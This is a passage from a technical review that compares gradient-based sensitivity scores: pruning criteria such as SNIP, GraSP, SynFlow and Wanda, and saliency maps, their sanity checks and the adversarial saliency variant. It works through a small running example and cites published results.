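SNIP and GraSP performed almost equally when pruning was moderate. Wang and colleagues removed 60% of ResNet-50's weights and measured ImageNet accuracy of 73.95% with SNIP and 74.02% with GraSP. At 90%, accuracy fell to 61.97% with SNIP and 68.14% with GraSP. Frankle and colleagues found a much smaller gap at 90%, with 65.7% for SNIP and 67.0% for GraSP, possibly because they used different training settings.

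Another test reversed each ranking, removing the weights ranked most important. Accuracy fell with SNIP, as it should, but did not change with GraSP. GraSP's advantage under heavy pruning may therefore have little to do with the theory behind its score.

### How a whole layer can disappear

At very high pruning rates, SNIP can remove every weight in one layer while other layers still have weights that could be pruned instead. No signal can then pass through that layer, so the network cannot learn. Tanaka, Yamins and colleagues (2020), in *Pruning neural networks without any data by iteratively conserving synaptic flow*, called this layer collapse and traced it to a conservation law.

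The law concerns the signed product of weight and gradient. Take a neuron with total input $z = \sum_k w_k a_k$. The derivative of the loss with respect to an incoming weight $w_k$ is $a_k\,\partial L/\partial z$, so the products for all incoming weights add up to

$$\sum_k w_k a_k \frac{\partial L}{\partial z} = z\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial z}$$

A similar calculation for the outgoing weights gives $a\,\partial L/\partial a$, where $a$ is the neuron's output. Many networks use the ReLU activation, which passes positive inputs unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. In both cases, the total of weight times gradient over the neuron's incoming weights equals the total over its outgoing weights.

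Summing over neurons shows that, in a simple fully connected network without bias terms, the scores in every layer add up to the same total. A layer with 100,000 weights therefore has an average score 100 times lower than a layer with 1,000. As a result, a single threshold for the whole network prunes the largest layer most heavily and can eventually remove all its weights.

The exact law does not hold for SNIP because SNIP uses absolute values, and a sum of absolute values need not equal the absolute value of the sum. Tanaka and colleagues still found that a layer's average SNIP score was roughly inversely proportional to its size in VGG-19, an image classifier. The pattern also held with batch normalisation, a common rescaling step between layers, even though the original law does not apply to that step.

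Their remedy, SynFlow, removes weights in 100 small rounds and recalculates the scores after each one. As a large layer shrinks, each remaining weight gets a larger share of the total score, which protects it in later rounds. SynFlow also replaces the training loss with a quantity that depends only on the sizes of the weights, so all scores are positive and the method needs no data. Tanaka and colleagues proved that a method with these properties avoids layer collapse whenever possible, as long as no round removes too many weights.

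In tests on 12 combinations of network and dataset, SynFlow was the most accurate method when less than about 3% of the weights remained. SNIP and GraSP were sometimes better under lighter pruning. Repeating SNIP in rounds delayed layer collapse but did not prevent it. Layer collapse is therefore mainly a danger at extreme pruning rates, although the tendency to remove weights from large layers exists at every rate.

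### The correct label and the average over examples

In the running example, we can treat X, Y and Z as weights with the value 1. Weight times gradient is then equal to the gradient, and SNIP's raw score is the size of the rate at which the log-probability of the correct answer changes. The normalised scores depend heavily on which answer is correct:

| Component | Score if A is correct | Score if B is correct | Score if C is correct |
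|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 0.926 | 0.946 |
| Y | 0.999 | 0.074 | 0.054 |
| Z | 0.001 | 0.00007 | 0.00005 |

If A is correct, SNIP ranks X last and would remove it first, although X is the component that most easily changes the answer. Removing X, which lowers it from 1 to 0, would give C more than 99% of the probability. If B or C is correct, the ranking matches the true order of fragility. Using a label can therefore improve or worsen the ranking, and a user who wants to know how stable the model's own answer is may not have a label.

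Averaging over examples can also hide a connection's importance, because positive and negative values cancel. Lee and colleagues average the loss over the batch before they differentiate it, and take the absolute value only at the end. Suppose a batch contains two questions on which the model behaves exactly as in the running example, with B correct on the first and C on the second. For X, weight times gradient is −5 on the first question and +7 on the second. The average is 1, so X's raw score is 1. Averaging the absolute values instead would give 6.

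The cancellation is complete if, over 20 such questions, A is correct on eight, B on seven and C on five. The total for X is 8 × 0 − 7 × 5 + 5 × 7 = 0. The total for Y is −8 × 0.6 + 12 × 0.4 = 0, and Z's total is also 0. SNIP cannot rank the three components because they all have a raw score of 0. This happens because the labels occur in the same proportions as the model's probabilities (40%, 35% and 25%). The better a model's probabilities match the real frequencies, the less useful its average gradient is for measuring how sensitive it is on individual questions.

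Averaging first is reasonable if the aim is to predict the effect on average loss, as in pruning. Lee and colleagues found that larger batches gave lower errors after pruning, so cancellation did not outweigh the benefit of using more examples. Cancellation is a more serious problem when searching for components that could change particular answers.

The order of operations can also vary between versions of SNIP. Tanaka and colleagues describe calculating the score in batches and adding up the results, using batches of only 16 images for ImageNet. If the absolute value is taken before the addition, contributions from different examples can cancel only within a batch, so the ranking depends on the batch size.

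Cancellation should matter most in trained networks, whose average gradient is close to zero. *Post-Training Neural Network Pruning using Graph Curvature* (2026) applied SNIP to trained image classifiers and found that on MNIST it did consistently worse than magnitude pruning, which removes the smallest weights. This result is consistent with cancellation hurting SNIP, but it does not show that cancellation was the cause.

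### Particular weights, or only layer proportions?

Suppose SNIP keeps 10 of the 100 weights in one layer and 50 of the 100 in another. Its success could come from choosing the right weights or merely from choosing the numbers 10 and 50. To find out, Frankle and colleagues kept the same number of weights in each layer as SNIP but picked them at random. They then trained the network as usual.

Shuffling did not reduce accuracy, and sometimes improved it, when SNIP, GraSP, SynFlow or magnitude pruning were applied before training. The tests used ResNet and VGG image classifiers on datasets including CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Drawing new random starting values for the surviving weights also made no difference to accuracy. For these networks, the useful part of SNIP's output was the share of weights to keep in each layer.

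Those shares were still useful. SNIP could remove 89.3% of ResNet-18's weights without losing accuracy, whereas purely random pruning could remove only 20%. Magnitude pruning after training could remove 96.5%, and shuffling did lower its accuracy, so the choice of particular weights mattered there.

Timing appears to explain much of the difference. When Frankle and colleagues partly trained a network before applying SNIP, its accuracy after pruning rose, and shuffling began to reduce that accuracy. Weight times gradient can therefore identify particular weights, but it seems to do so only after the network has learned something. Frankle and colleagues did not establish why it fails before training.

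Singh and Liu (2021), in *Why is Pruning at Initialization Immune to Reinitializing and Shuffling?*, offered a partial explanation. They measured the distance between the distributions of the surviving weights before and after shuffling. For SNIP on ResNet-20, the distance was 0.015 after shuffling within layers and 0.048 when they replaced SNIP with random pruning of the whole network. Shuffling leaves a layer with a similar mix of large and small weights, which makes the equal accuracy less surprising but does not guarantee that the network will learn equally well.

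Tanaka and colleagues replied that the shuffling test does not undermine SynFlow, because its purpose is to find safe proportions for each layer, which they considered difficult in itself. They also pointed out that reversing SynFlow's ranking sharply reduced accuracy, and mentioned unpublished results in which shuffling had a larger effect on fully connected networks. The reply is a good defence of SynFlow but a weaker one of SNIP, which Lee and colleagues presented as a way to find important connections.

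Theory also gives a reason to expect shuffling to have an effect in fully connected networks. *Pruning at Initialisation through the lens of Graphon Limit* (Pham, Ta and Tran-Thanh, 2026) studies networks with one hidden layer as the numbers of inputs and neurons grow without limit. Under SNIP, a connection is more likely to survive if its input value is large or its neuron strongly affects the output, whereas random and magnitude pruning give every connection in the layer the same chance. SNIP therefore selects input features, and shuffling would destroy that selection.

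The two findings may both be right. In a fully connected network, each first-layer weight connects to one pixel, and some pixels are nearly always blank. The networks in the shuffling test are convolutional, which means they apply the same small set of weights at every position in the image. They have no weights tied to blank pixels, so choosing carefully which weights to remove helps less.

Layer proportions matter outside SNIP too. *Bayesian Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2026) tested sparse networks found by repeated training and pruning. Shuffling which weights were kept within each layer gave accuracy comparable to the original selection for ResNet18 and VGG11, but the original selection was clearly better for ViT-tiny, a small transformer. Results from convolutional image classifiers may therefore be a poor guide to language models, which are also transformers.

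### Weight times gradient in language models

Pruning a language model differs from the task Lee and colleagues designed SNIP for. The model is already trained, and retraining it after pruning often takes too much compute, so the remaining weights have to work as they are. Labels are easy to obtain, because the correct answer at each position in ordinary text is the next token.

A leading method for this task uses no gradient at all. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, introduced Wanda, which multiplies the size of each weight by the size of the activations that enter through it:

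$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\,\|X_j\|_2$$

Here $W_{ij}$ connects input $j$ to output $i$, and $\|X_j\|_2$ is the square root of the sum of input $j$'s squared activations over all tokens in a sample of text. Large language models have a few activations about 100 times as large as the rest. A weight of 0.1 with an input activation of 100 contributes 10 to its neuron, while a weight of 1 with an input activation of 1 contributes 1. Magnitude pruning would remove the first weight because it is smaller, but Wanda would keep it and remove the second.

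Wanda's formula contains two of the three factors in SNIP's score. It omits $\partial L/\partial z$, the effect of the receiving neuron on the loss. This omission matters less because Wanda compares only weights that lead to the same neuron. On a single token, these weights all share the same value of $\partial L/\partial z$, so SNIP and Wanda would rank them identically unless that value is zero. Over many tokens, the rankings can differ because SNIP adds signed values, which can cancel, while Wanda adds squares.

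Sun and colleagues removed half the weights in the main layers of several LLaMA models and measured mean accuracy on seven tasks. LLaMA 7B scored 59.99% before pruning, 54.21% after Wanda and 46.94% after magnitude pruning. For the largest LLaMA-2 model, 70B, Wanda lowered accuracy only from 67.08% to 67.03%. SparseGPT, a second-order method that needs more computation, gave similar results. But Wanda does not solve the problem of interactions between weights. *Don't Be Greedy, Just Relax! Pruning LLMs via Frank-Wolfe* (2025) shows that Wanda and SparseGPT both evaluate the removal of one weight at a time.

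Another reason to leave gradients out is the computation they require. *StructPrune* (2025) uses a version of Wanda to estimate the importance of layers, on the grounds that scores such as SNIP are often computationally demanding or numerically unstable in large models. Gradients can still add useful information, and *TriSP* (2026) describes two methods that use them to extend Wanda's score. GBLM-Pruner adds a gradient term and consistently outperformed both Wanda and SparseGPT on LLaMA-2-7B with half the weights removed. Wanda++ saves memory by computing gradients within one block of layers at a time.

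A less favourable result comes from Jamshidi and Shvets (2026), in *PALS*, who used gradients to decide how much to prune each layer. They removed half the weights of LLaMA-2-7B and used Wanda's score to choose weights within each layer. They then measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better:

| How the pruning was divided among layers | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| No pruning | 5.33 |
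| By the size of the largest activations | 10.96 |
| Equally | 12.92 |
| At random | 24.37 |
| By the sum of weight times gradient | 38.61 |
| By the size of the gradient | 47.32 |

Dividing the pruning among layers by weight times gradient worked worse than dividing it at random. This is almost the opposite of what Frankle and colleagues found in untrained networks, where SNIP's layer proportions were its most useful output. However, the gradient results come from single runs. Jamshidi and Shvets also write that layers with higher scores lose fewer weights, but their formula increases the pruning rate as the score rises. If the experiment followed the formula, it pruned the most sensitive layers hardest, and the poor result would not count against gradient scores.

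Weight times gradient has worked better for finding the few weights that matter most, as in Datta and colleagues' experiment on Llama 3.2 3B, than for finding the many that a model can do without. Wei and colleagues (2024) used scores of this kind to find weights that language models' safety behaviour depends on.

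## Saliency maps: the gradient of one class score, and the version that discards signs

A saliency map scores each pixel of an image by how strongly it affects the score of one class. Unlike SNIP, it needs no correct label, because the user chooses the class to examine. Researchers mostly use these maps to find the part of an image that a classifier responds to. The name now covers two different formulas, and a result for one may not hold for the other.

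### The gradient of one logit

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, begin with a linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the products. In such a model, the size of a pixel's weight shows how much the pixel matters to the class. A deep network is not linear, but the first-order approximation replaces it with a linear model that is accurate close to a given image $I_0$. The weights of that model are the derivatives of the class's logit $S_c$:

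$$w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

The saliency map is the absolute value of $w$ at each pixel. A colour pixel has three values, for red, green and blue, and the map keeps the largest of the three:

$$M_{ij} = \max_k |w_{ijk}|$$

One backward sweep gives the whole map, however many classes the network has.

Simonyan and colleagues expected the pixels with the largest derivatives to lie on the object, and they tested this in a contest for locating objects in photographs. They took the top 5% of pixels as samples of the object's colours and the bottom 30% as samples of the background. A standard segmentation method filled in the rest of the object. With five guesses per image, the error rate was 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winning entry, which had learned from marked object locations. The maps therefore contained information about location even though the network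 had been trained only on class labels, but the segmentation step also contributed to the result.

In the running example, we can treat X, Y and Z as pixels. Their saliency is the absolute rate at which each one moves the chosen logit:

| Component | Map for A | Map for B | Map for C | Size of the smallest change that alters the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 5 | 7 | 0.027 |
| Y | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.134 |
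| Z | 0.001 | 0 | 0 | 134 |

Users normally draw the map for the predicted class, which is A. That map ranks X last, even below Z, because X changes the answer by raising B's logit and does not affect A's. In the maps for B and C, X scores highest and Y scores 0, although lowering Y would make B the answer.

### Why logits, and what they leave undetermined

Simonyan and colleagues explain why they prefer logits in another part of the paper, where they generate images that maximise a class's score. A class's probability can rise merely because the logits of other classes fall, whereas maximising the logit keeps the process focused on the class itself. The images they generated from probabilities were also less clear. The same reasoning suits a saliency map meant to find the evidence for one class. It suits the search for fragile components less well, because the behaviour of the other classes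 matters just as much there.

Logits also avoid the saturation that shrinks the Jacobian norm for confident predictions. If A had a probability of 0.998, raising Y would still increase A's logit at a rate of 1, but its log-probability at a rate of only 0.002.

The price is that a single logit has no fixed meaning, because adding the same number to all the logits changes no probability. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that this number may vary with the input. Let $g(x)$ be any differentiable function of the image, and let a second network have the logits

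$$\tilde S_i(x) = S_i(x) + g(x)$$

for every class $i$. The two networks assign identical probabilities to every image and have identical losses. Their saliency maps can differ without limit, because the gradient of each logit now includes the gradient of $g$.

Suppose that $g = 3X - Y$. X then moves the three logits at rates of 3, 8 and −4 instead of 0, 5 and −7, while Y moves them at rates of 0, −1 and −1 instead of 1, 0 and 0. The map for A now gives X a score of 3 and Y a score of 0. The ranking has changed from Y, Z, X to X, Z, Y, even though the two networks give the same answers for all values of the three components.

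*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) shows the problem in the image classifier VGG19. After an alteration of this kind, heat maps based on logits highlighted the upper left corner of the image regardless of the class, while heat maps based on probabilities did not change. The heat maps were computed at the last convolutional layer rather than at the pixels, but the same algebra applies.

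The alteration was deliberate, and nothing in ordinary training favors hiding a map in this way. However, the usual training loss depends only on the probabilities, so it does not directly control the part that all the logits share. Srinivas and Fleuret therefore asked why the maps of ordinary networks look meaningful. To answer this, they interpret each logit as an estimate, up to a constant, of how common an image is among images of a class. On this reading, the gradient of a logit shows which pixel changes would make the image more typical of that class. The gradient may then follow a bird's outline because birds in the training data have that outline, whether or not the network uses it to tell birds from other classes.

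To test this, they trained versions of an 18-layer image classifier on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. One version had a penalty that brought the implied distribution closer to real images, and another had a penalty that pushed it further away. They then replaced the pixels each map ranked least relevant with the image's mean value and measured the accuracy. The first penalty improved the maps, and the second made them worse. Maps from the first version even identified the pixels irrelevant to the standard network better than that network's own maps did.

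The result fits the hypothesis, but smoothness may explain part of it. A third version, trained to keep its gradients short but not to match the data, produced equally good maps and the most recognisable artificial images. Accuracy fell in both versions with better maps, from 78.0% to 72.2% in the one trained to match the data and to 76.6% in the one with short gradients.

Srinivas and Fleuret advise against using logit gradients to interpret a classifier. The gradient of a log-probability and the gradient of the difference between two logits both avoid the problem they describe, because the shared function cancels out. Both can still be manipulated in other ways. Srinivas and Fleuret show in an appendix that adding a tiny but very rapid ripple to the loss can change its gradient enormously while barely changing its value.

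Users of saliency maps often do not state which output they differentiate. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) finds that papers rarely distinguish between explaining logits and explaining probabilities, although gradient methods give considerably different results for the two. Logits were better at locating the relevant region, which is a reason to use them for finding objects but little evidence about which components could change the model's answer.

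### Noise and smoothing

Plain gradient maps look grainy. Smilkov and colleagues suspect that the grain comes from rapid fluctuations in the derivatives, though they consider it possible that the network really does rely on scattered pixels. They moved an image a very short distance in a random direction, too little for a person to see the difference, and tracked the derivatives for one pixel along the way. The derivatives changed sharply even though the network classified every image on the path correctly. A derivative at one exact point may therefore reveal little about the network's behaviour nearby.

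SmoothGrad therefore averages the gradient over $n$ noisy copies of the image:

$$\hat M_c(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} M_c(x + \epsilon_k), \qquad \epsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

Here $M_c$ is the signed gradient. *SmoothGrad: removing noise by adding noise* recommends noise with a standard deviation of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values, and reports little visible improvement beyond 50 noisy copies of the image. A map made from 50 copies takes 50 backward sweeps instead of one.

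Because the average keeps the signs, a pixel can disappear from the map when its derivatives on different copies cancel. VarGrad, which uses the variance of the derivatives instead of their mean, still gives such a pixel a high score. Smilkov and colleagues also found that whether it helps to keep the signs depends on the images. In MNIST the digits are always white, so a positive derivative indicates evidence for the class. In ordinary photographs a ball may be darker or lighter than its background, and absolute values gave clearer pictures.

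Smoothing does not change the scores in the running example, because the logits of X, Y and Z change at constant rates. Every noisy copy has the same gradient, so X still scores 0 on the map for A. SmoothGrad can correct for a gradient that fluctuates from point to point, but X's low score comes from the choice of output.

Smilkov and colleagues judged their maps by eye, on a sample of 200 images, because nobody knows what the correct map of a real network looks like. Ye and Farnia (2025), in *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, measured two properties that do not require a correct map. Stability is how little the map changes when the network is trained on a different sample of the same kind of data, and fidelity is how close the smoothed map stays to the plain gradient. When they trained networks on two separate halves of the ImageNet photo dataset, the plain maps of the same test image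 differed noticeably, while the smoothed maps were much more alike.

Their proofs describe a trade-off between the two properties. The upper limit on instability falls as the noise level $\sigma$ rises, though no faster than in proportion to $1/\sigma$. The upper limit on the distance from the plain gradient is

$$\Lambda\,\sigma\sqrt{m}$$

where $m$ is the number of input values and $\Lambda$ depends on the sizes of the network's weight matrices. Doubling the noise doubles this limit. These are worst-case limits, so the actual loss of fidelity may be much smaller, and for a linear model it is zero. Ye and Farnia's experiments on standard image datasets nevertheless showed the same pattern.

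The right amount of smoothing depends on the purpose. A doctor who wants to learn which region of a scan is associated with a disease needs a map that would look similar if the network had been trained on other patients' scans. An engineer who wants to know why a particular network misclassified an image needs the gradient of that network, including its peculiarities. Searching for fragile components is closer to the engineer's task, because a peculiarity of a single network can still change its answer.

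### Tests with random weights and random labels

A saliency map may look convincing because of the image alone. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) compared several kinds of map with the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using any network. Some of the maps looked strikingly similar to that output. The paper introduced two tests of whether a map depends on what the network has learned.

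The first test replaces the network's trained weights with random ones in stages, from the output back towards the input. Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, took 17 stages. After each stage, the test redraws the map and measures its similarity to the original, mainly by the correlation between the two maps' pixel rankings. The second test trains a new network on the same images with shuffled labels until it has memorised more than 95% of them. This network has learned nothing useful about the classes, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

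Plain gradients passed both tests, as did Grad-CAM, which combines gradients and activations in the last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation discards negative values as it carries the gradient backwards through the network. It produces particularly sharp maps, but they hardly changed when the weights were randomized. A method that gives the same map for a trained network and a random one can't help find faults in the trained network.

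Methods such as integrated gradients, which averages gradients along a path to the image, multiply the gradient by the pixel values. A bird remained visible in these maps after many layers were randomized, because its outline came from the image, which hadn't changed. But the correlation between the original signed map and the new one dropped to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. People who look only at absolute values could easily miss this change.

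Adebayo and colleagues also explain how edges can appear in a map without any learning. Their example is a network that slides one small filter over the image, then applies a ReLU and a sum. The derivative for a pixel is the sum of the filter weights at the nearby positions where the ReLU is active. In a uniform region, the same positions are active around every pixel, so the derivative is constant. At an edge, the pattern of active positions changes, which changes the derivative, so outlines appear in the map even if the filter is random.

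Passing the tests is only weak evidence that a method is good. A network with random weights has random gradients, so a plain gradient map is almost certain to change when the weights are randomized. The tests can detect a method that ignores the network, but a method that passes may still highlight the wrong pixels. In the running example, the map for A depends entirely on the network and still ranks the most fragile component last.

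Failing the sanity checks may also matter less than it first appeared. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the outcome depends on the images. If a photograph contains one object on a plain background, a trained network and a random one may both respond mainly to that object. Its experiments instead used images with two objects and networks trained to classify only one of them, so a good map should highlight only that object. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed this version, so the tests gave no reason to prefer either.

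Similarity scores can also be misleading in the random-weight test. *Playing the network backward* (2026), which repeated the test on a convolutional network and a vision transformer, cites work from 2023 showing that similarity can stay high because some of the image's structure survives the randomisation. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) applied the test to VGG16 by randomising its last three fully connected layers. The plain gradient's similarity to the original map was between 0.19 and 0.42 on three measures, while the similarity for SplitLRP, another method, stayed close to 1 on two of them. The plain gradient therefore still passes the test in newer experiments. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a review that tabulates such results, cautions that they depend on the implementation, the network and the dataset.

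### Whether the maps find what matters

In a photograph that shows both a dog and a cat, the saliency map for "dog" should differ from the map for "cat". Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues (2020), in *There and Back Again*, found that maps become less specific to the chosen class as they move from the output towards the input, and cite earlier evidence that plain gradient maps tend to look alike for different classes. All logits may share a function that contributes to this similarity by adding the same gradient to every class's map. Smilkov and colleagues dealt with the overlap by scaling the maps of two classes to the same range and subtracting one from the other. Such comparisons come closer to showing why the network prefers one class to the other.

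Another way to judge a map is to alter the pixels it ranks highest and see how much the output changes. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study of breast MRI scans, lists choices that can affect the result, including the size of the altered patches, the values that replace them, and whether the test measures confidence in the predicted class or the correct one. It also describes an earlier benchmark that removed the highest-ranked pixels and retrained the network, in which several methods did little better than a random ranking. Srinivas and Fleuret add that such tests should record changes in probability or accuracy, because a change in a logit may come from the shared function.

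*Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 explanation methods, including plain gradients and SmoothGrad, on eight networks. Rankings from convolutional networks did not reliably carry over to vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and relate them through attention. Gradient maps deteriorated in Swin, a transformer that restricts attention to small windows, whose boundaries can leave visible marks on the maps. One of the study's measures of whether a map reflects the network's behaviour hardly distinguished between the methods. Most of the classic evidence about saliency maps comes from convolutional networks, so it may not hold for transformers.

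Some evaluations still rely on human judgement. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) asked 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision to rate plain gradient maps from networks trained in different ways, both on how well each map explained the decision and on how much it made them trust the classification. These ratings measure how helpful a map seems. A map can look clear yet be almost independent of the network's weights, as was already known from guided backpropagation.

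### A score with the same name that combines several classes

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, changed the formula to suit a different question. They wanted to know which input values would make a network favour a chosen target class $t$ if those values increased. A useful component should raise the output of the target class and lower the combined output of the others. With $F_j$ for the output of class $j$, their adversarial saliency map is

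$$S_i = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \dfrac{\partial F_t}{\partial x_i} < 0 \ \text{ or } \ \displaystyle\sum_{j \ne t}\frac{\partial F_j}{\partial x_i} > 0 \\[2ex] \dfrac{\partial F_t}{\partial x_i}\,\left|\displaystyle\sum_{j \ne t}\frac{\partial F_j}{\partial x_i}\right| & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The first line is the sign rule, which sets a component's score to zero if increasing the component would move either quantity in the wrong direction. A companion map reverses both conditions to find components whose decrease would favour the target.

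Dai and colleagues use this form in their comparison of sensitivity scores, but they call it the saliency map and cite Simonyan and colleagues. They make two changes. The target is the class that the model already predicts, whereas Papernot and colleagues chose a different class from the predicted one. The output is the negative log-probability, $f_y = -\log p_y$, so the signs are the other way round:

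$$S = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \dfrac{\partial f_{\text{pred}}}{\partial \omega} < 0 \ \text{ or } \ \displaystyle\sum_{y \ne \text{pred}}\frac{\partial f_y}{\partial \omega} > 0 \\[2ex] -\dfrac{\partial f_{\text{pred}}}{\partial \omega}\displaystyle\sum_{y \ne \text{pred}}\frac{\partial f_y}{\partial \omega} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Under this formula, a component can score above zero only if increasing it makes the predicted class less probable. Dai and colleagues criticise saliency maps for losing information by setting many gradients to zero. That is true of this formula, but the map of Simonyan and colleagues uses only one class and doesn't set gradients to zero based on their sign. If Dai and colleagues' experiments followed the printed formula, their "saliency" results are evidence only about the adversarial version.

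### What the sign rule discards

The signs of Y's rates depend on an arbitrary choice of how we record Y. If Y is the brightness of a pixel and we record its darkness instead, raising this reversed Y lowers A's logit at a rate of 1, and all of Y's other rates change sign too. The pixel and the network are the same, and a change of 0.134 still alters the answer.

| Component | Rates of $-\log p$ (A, B, C) | Plain map for A | Score with the sign rule | Size of the smallest change that alters the answer |
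|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0, −5, 7 | 0 | 0 | 0.027 |
| Y | −0.6, 0.4, 0.4 | 1 | 0 | 0.134 |
| Y reversed | 0.6, −0.4, −0.4 | 1 | 0.48 | 0.134 |
| Z | −0.0006, 0.0004, 0.0004 | 0.001 | 0 | 134 |

Y scores 0 because increasing it makes A more probable, even though decreasing it by 0.134 changes the answer. The reversed version scores 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. The plain map gives both versions 1 because it takes the absolute value. All three original components score 0 under the sign rule, so it cannot distinguish the fragile X from the practically irrelevant Z.

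Using the log-probability without the minus sign would only swap the results for Y and its reversed version. A user who wants to detect both also needs the companion map. *Maximal Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack* (2018) describes a variant that does not require choosing between increases and decreases.

Very few single pixels met both conditions, so Papernot and colleagues scored pixels in pairs. In their illustration, one pixel has a derivative of 5 for the target class and derivatives that sum to 0.1 for the other classes. A second pixel has −0.5 and −6. Each scores 0 by itself, the first because it slightly violates the second condition, despite its large effect on the target. The pair's totals are 4.5 and −5.9, which meet both conditions and give a score of 26.55.

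### When the other classes add nothing

The sum over the other classes appears to bring in information that the plain saliency map lacks. With probabilities it brings in none. All the probabilities add up to 1, so their derivatives add up to 0, and therefore

$$\sum_{j \ne t}\frac{\partial p_j}{\partial x_i} = -\frac{\partial p_t}{\partial x_i}$$

The two conditions of the sign rule become equivalent. If a component meets them, its score is the square of the target's derivative. Squaring preserves the order of positive numbers, so the score ranks these components in the same order as the target's derivative would. For example, Y changes the three probabilities at rates of 0.24, −0.14 and −0.10. The last two add up to −0.24, so the score for target A is 0.24², or 0.0576.

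Papernot and colleagues define their score with probabilities but compute it from the layer before the softmax, because they found that the softmax produced extreme derivatives and made the maps less accurate. They also note that the outputs of the earlier layer do not add up to 1, so the second condition has a purpose there. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) points out this use of logits and reports that a later version used the softmax output instead. By the identity above, that switch removes the contribution of the other classes.

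With logits or log-probabilities, the derivatives of the other classes can add information, because they need not cancel against the target's. But the formula sums these derivatives before taking the absolute value, so opposite changes still cancel. For example, suppose a variant of X changes the log-probabilities of A, B and C at rates of −1, 4 and −4. Like X, it closes the gap between A and B at a rate of 5 per unit, so increasing it by 0.027 changes the answer. Yet the variant scores 0, because the rates for B and C add up to 0.

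A second reason X scores 0 is that the formula multiplies the sum by the derivative for A, which is 0. X would therefore score 0 however the other classes' scores changed.

Weighting the classes does not necessarily prevent cancellation. *Probabilistic Jacobian-based Saliency Maps Attacks* (2020) multiplies each other class's logit derivative by that class's probability, on the grounds that a probability already near zero can hardly fall further. For X, with A as the target, the unweighted sum of the logit rates is 5 − 7 = −2. The weighted sum is 0.35 × 5 − 0.25 × 7 = 0, so the terms cancel completely.

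The choice of target makes a larger difference. With logits and B as the target, as in the original use of the score, X has a target derivative of 5 and a sum of −7 for the other classes, so it scores 35 and ranks first, as it should. Y still scores 0, and would also score 0 on the companion map, because it does not change B's logit. With C as the target, X also drops to 0, since increasing it makes C less probable.

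## Why a score for the predicted class misses changes among the other choices

The plain saliency map for A gives X a score of 0 because it uses only A's logit. X also scores 0 if we differentiate A's log-probability instead, even though that depends on all three logits. Dai and colleagues object that such scores concentrate on the class the model already predicts and neglect the probabilities of the other choices. The objection is sound, but their example does not demonstrate it.

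### Which formulas the objection applies to

Dai and colleagues compare FI with two scores based on $f = -\log p_{\text{pred}}$, the negative log-probability of the predicted class. They call the first the Jacobian norm and the second SNIP:

$$\left\|\frac{\partial f}{\partial \omega}\right\|_2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \left\|\omega \odot \frac{\partial f}{\partial \omega}\right\|_2$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying each component's value by its derivative. For a single component, the first score is the size of the derivative, and the second is that size times the size of the component's value. In the running example every component has the value 1, so both scores are 0 for X, 0.6 for Y and 0.0006 for Z.

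Both formulas differ from the originals. The Jacobian of Novak and colleagues has a row for every class, so it includes changes among the other choices, and it gives X the highest score of the three components. The score of Lee and colleagues uses the correct answer instead of the predicted one, so it can detect X when the model is wrong.

The objection therefore applies to the original SNIP only on questions that the model answers correctly, which are most questions for an accurate model. The objection also applies to FI, because its numerator contains the same derivative of the predicted class's log-probability, which is 0 for X.

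### Testing the example

Dai and colleagues illustrate the objection with two sets of probabilities for four choices. In the first, A has 0.88 and the other three have 0.05, 0.05 and 0.02. (They give A 0.9, but that makes the total 1.02.) In the second, A has only 0.3, B and C have 0.25 each, and D has 0.2. The model selects A in both cases, but the second answer is less stable because a small change could make another choice the most probable.

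To see whether the predicted-class score neglects this difference, we can treat the four logits themselves as the components. *GIF* (2026), a paper on controlling the flow of information in language models, gives the gradient of a token's log-probability with respect to the logits. It is a vector with 1 for that token and 0 for all others, minus the vector of probabilities. For A, its squared length is

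$$(1-p_A)^2 + \sum_{j\neq A} p_j^2$$

The first set gives 0.12² + 0.05² + 0.05² + 0.02², or about 0.020. The second gives 0.70² + 0.25² + 0.25² + 0.20², or 0.655. The score is the square root of this sum, so it rises from 0.14 to 0.81. The score does change when the distribution flattens, because the softmax makes the gradient depend on every probability.

A fairer example for the objection keeps A's probability fixed. Suppose the probabilities are (0.40, 0.39, 0.11, 0.10) on one question and (0.40, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20) on another. The margin is 27 times as large on the second question (0.025 versus 0.693), but the gradient lengths differ by only about 5% (0.73 versus 0.69).

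An inequality from Novak and colleagues' appendix shows why the score reacts so little. With $n$ choices, the squares of the other probabilities add up to at least $(1-p_A)^2/(n-1)$ and at most $(1-p_A)^2$. The length of the gradient must therefore lie between

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{n}{n-1}}\,(1-p_A) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sqrt{2}\,(1-p_A)$$

For four choices, the upper limit is only 22% above the lower one. So the length depends almost entirely on how far A's probability is below 1, and hardly on whether the remaining probability is concentrated on one other choice or spread over several.

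### How the other choices cancel

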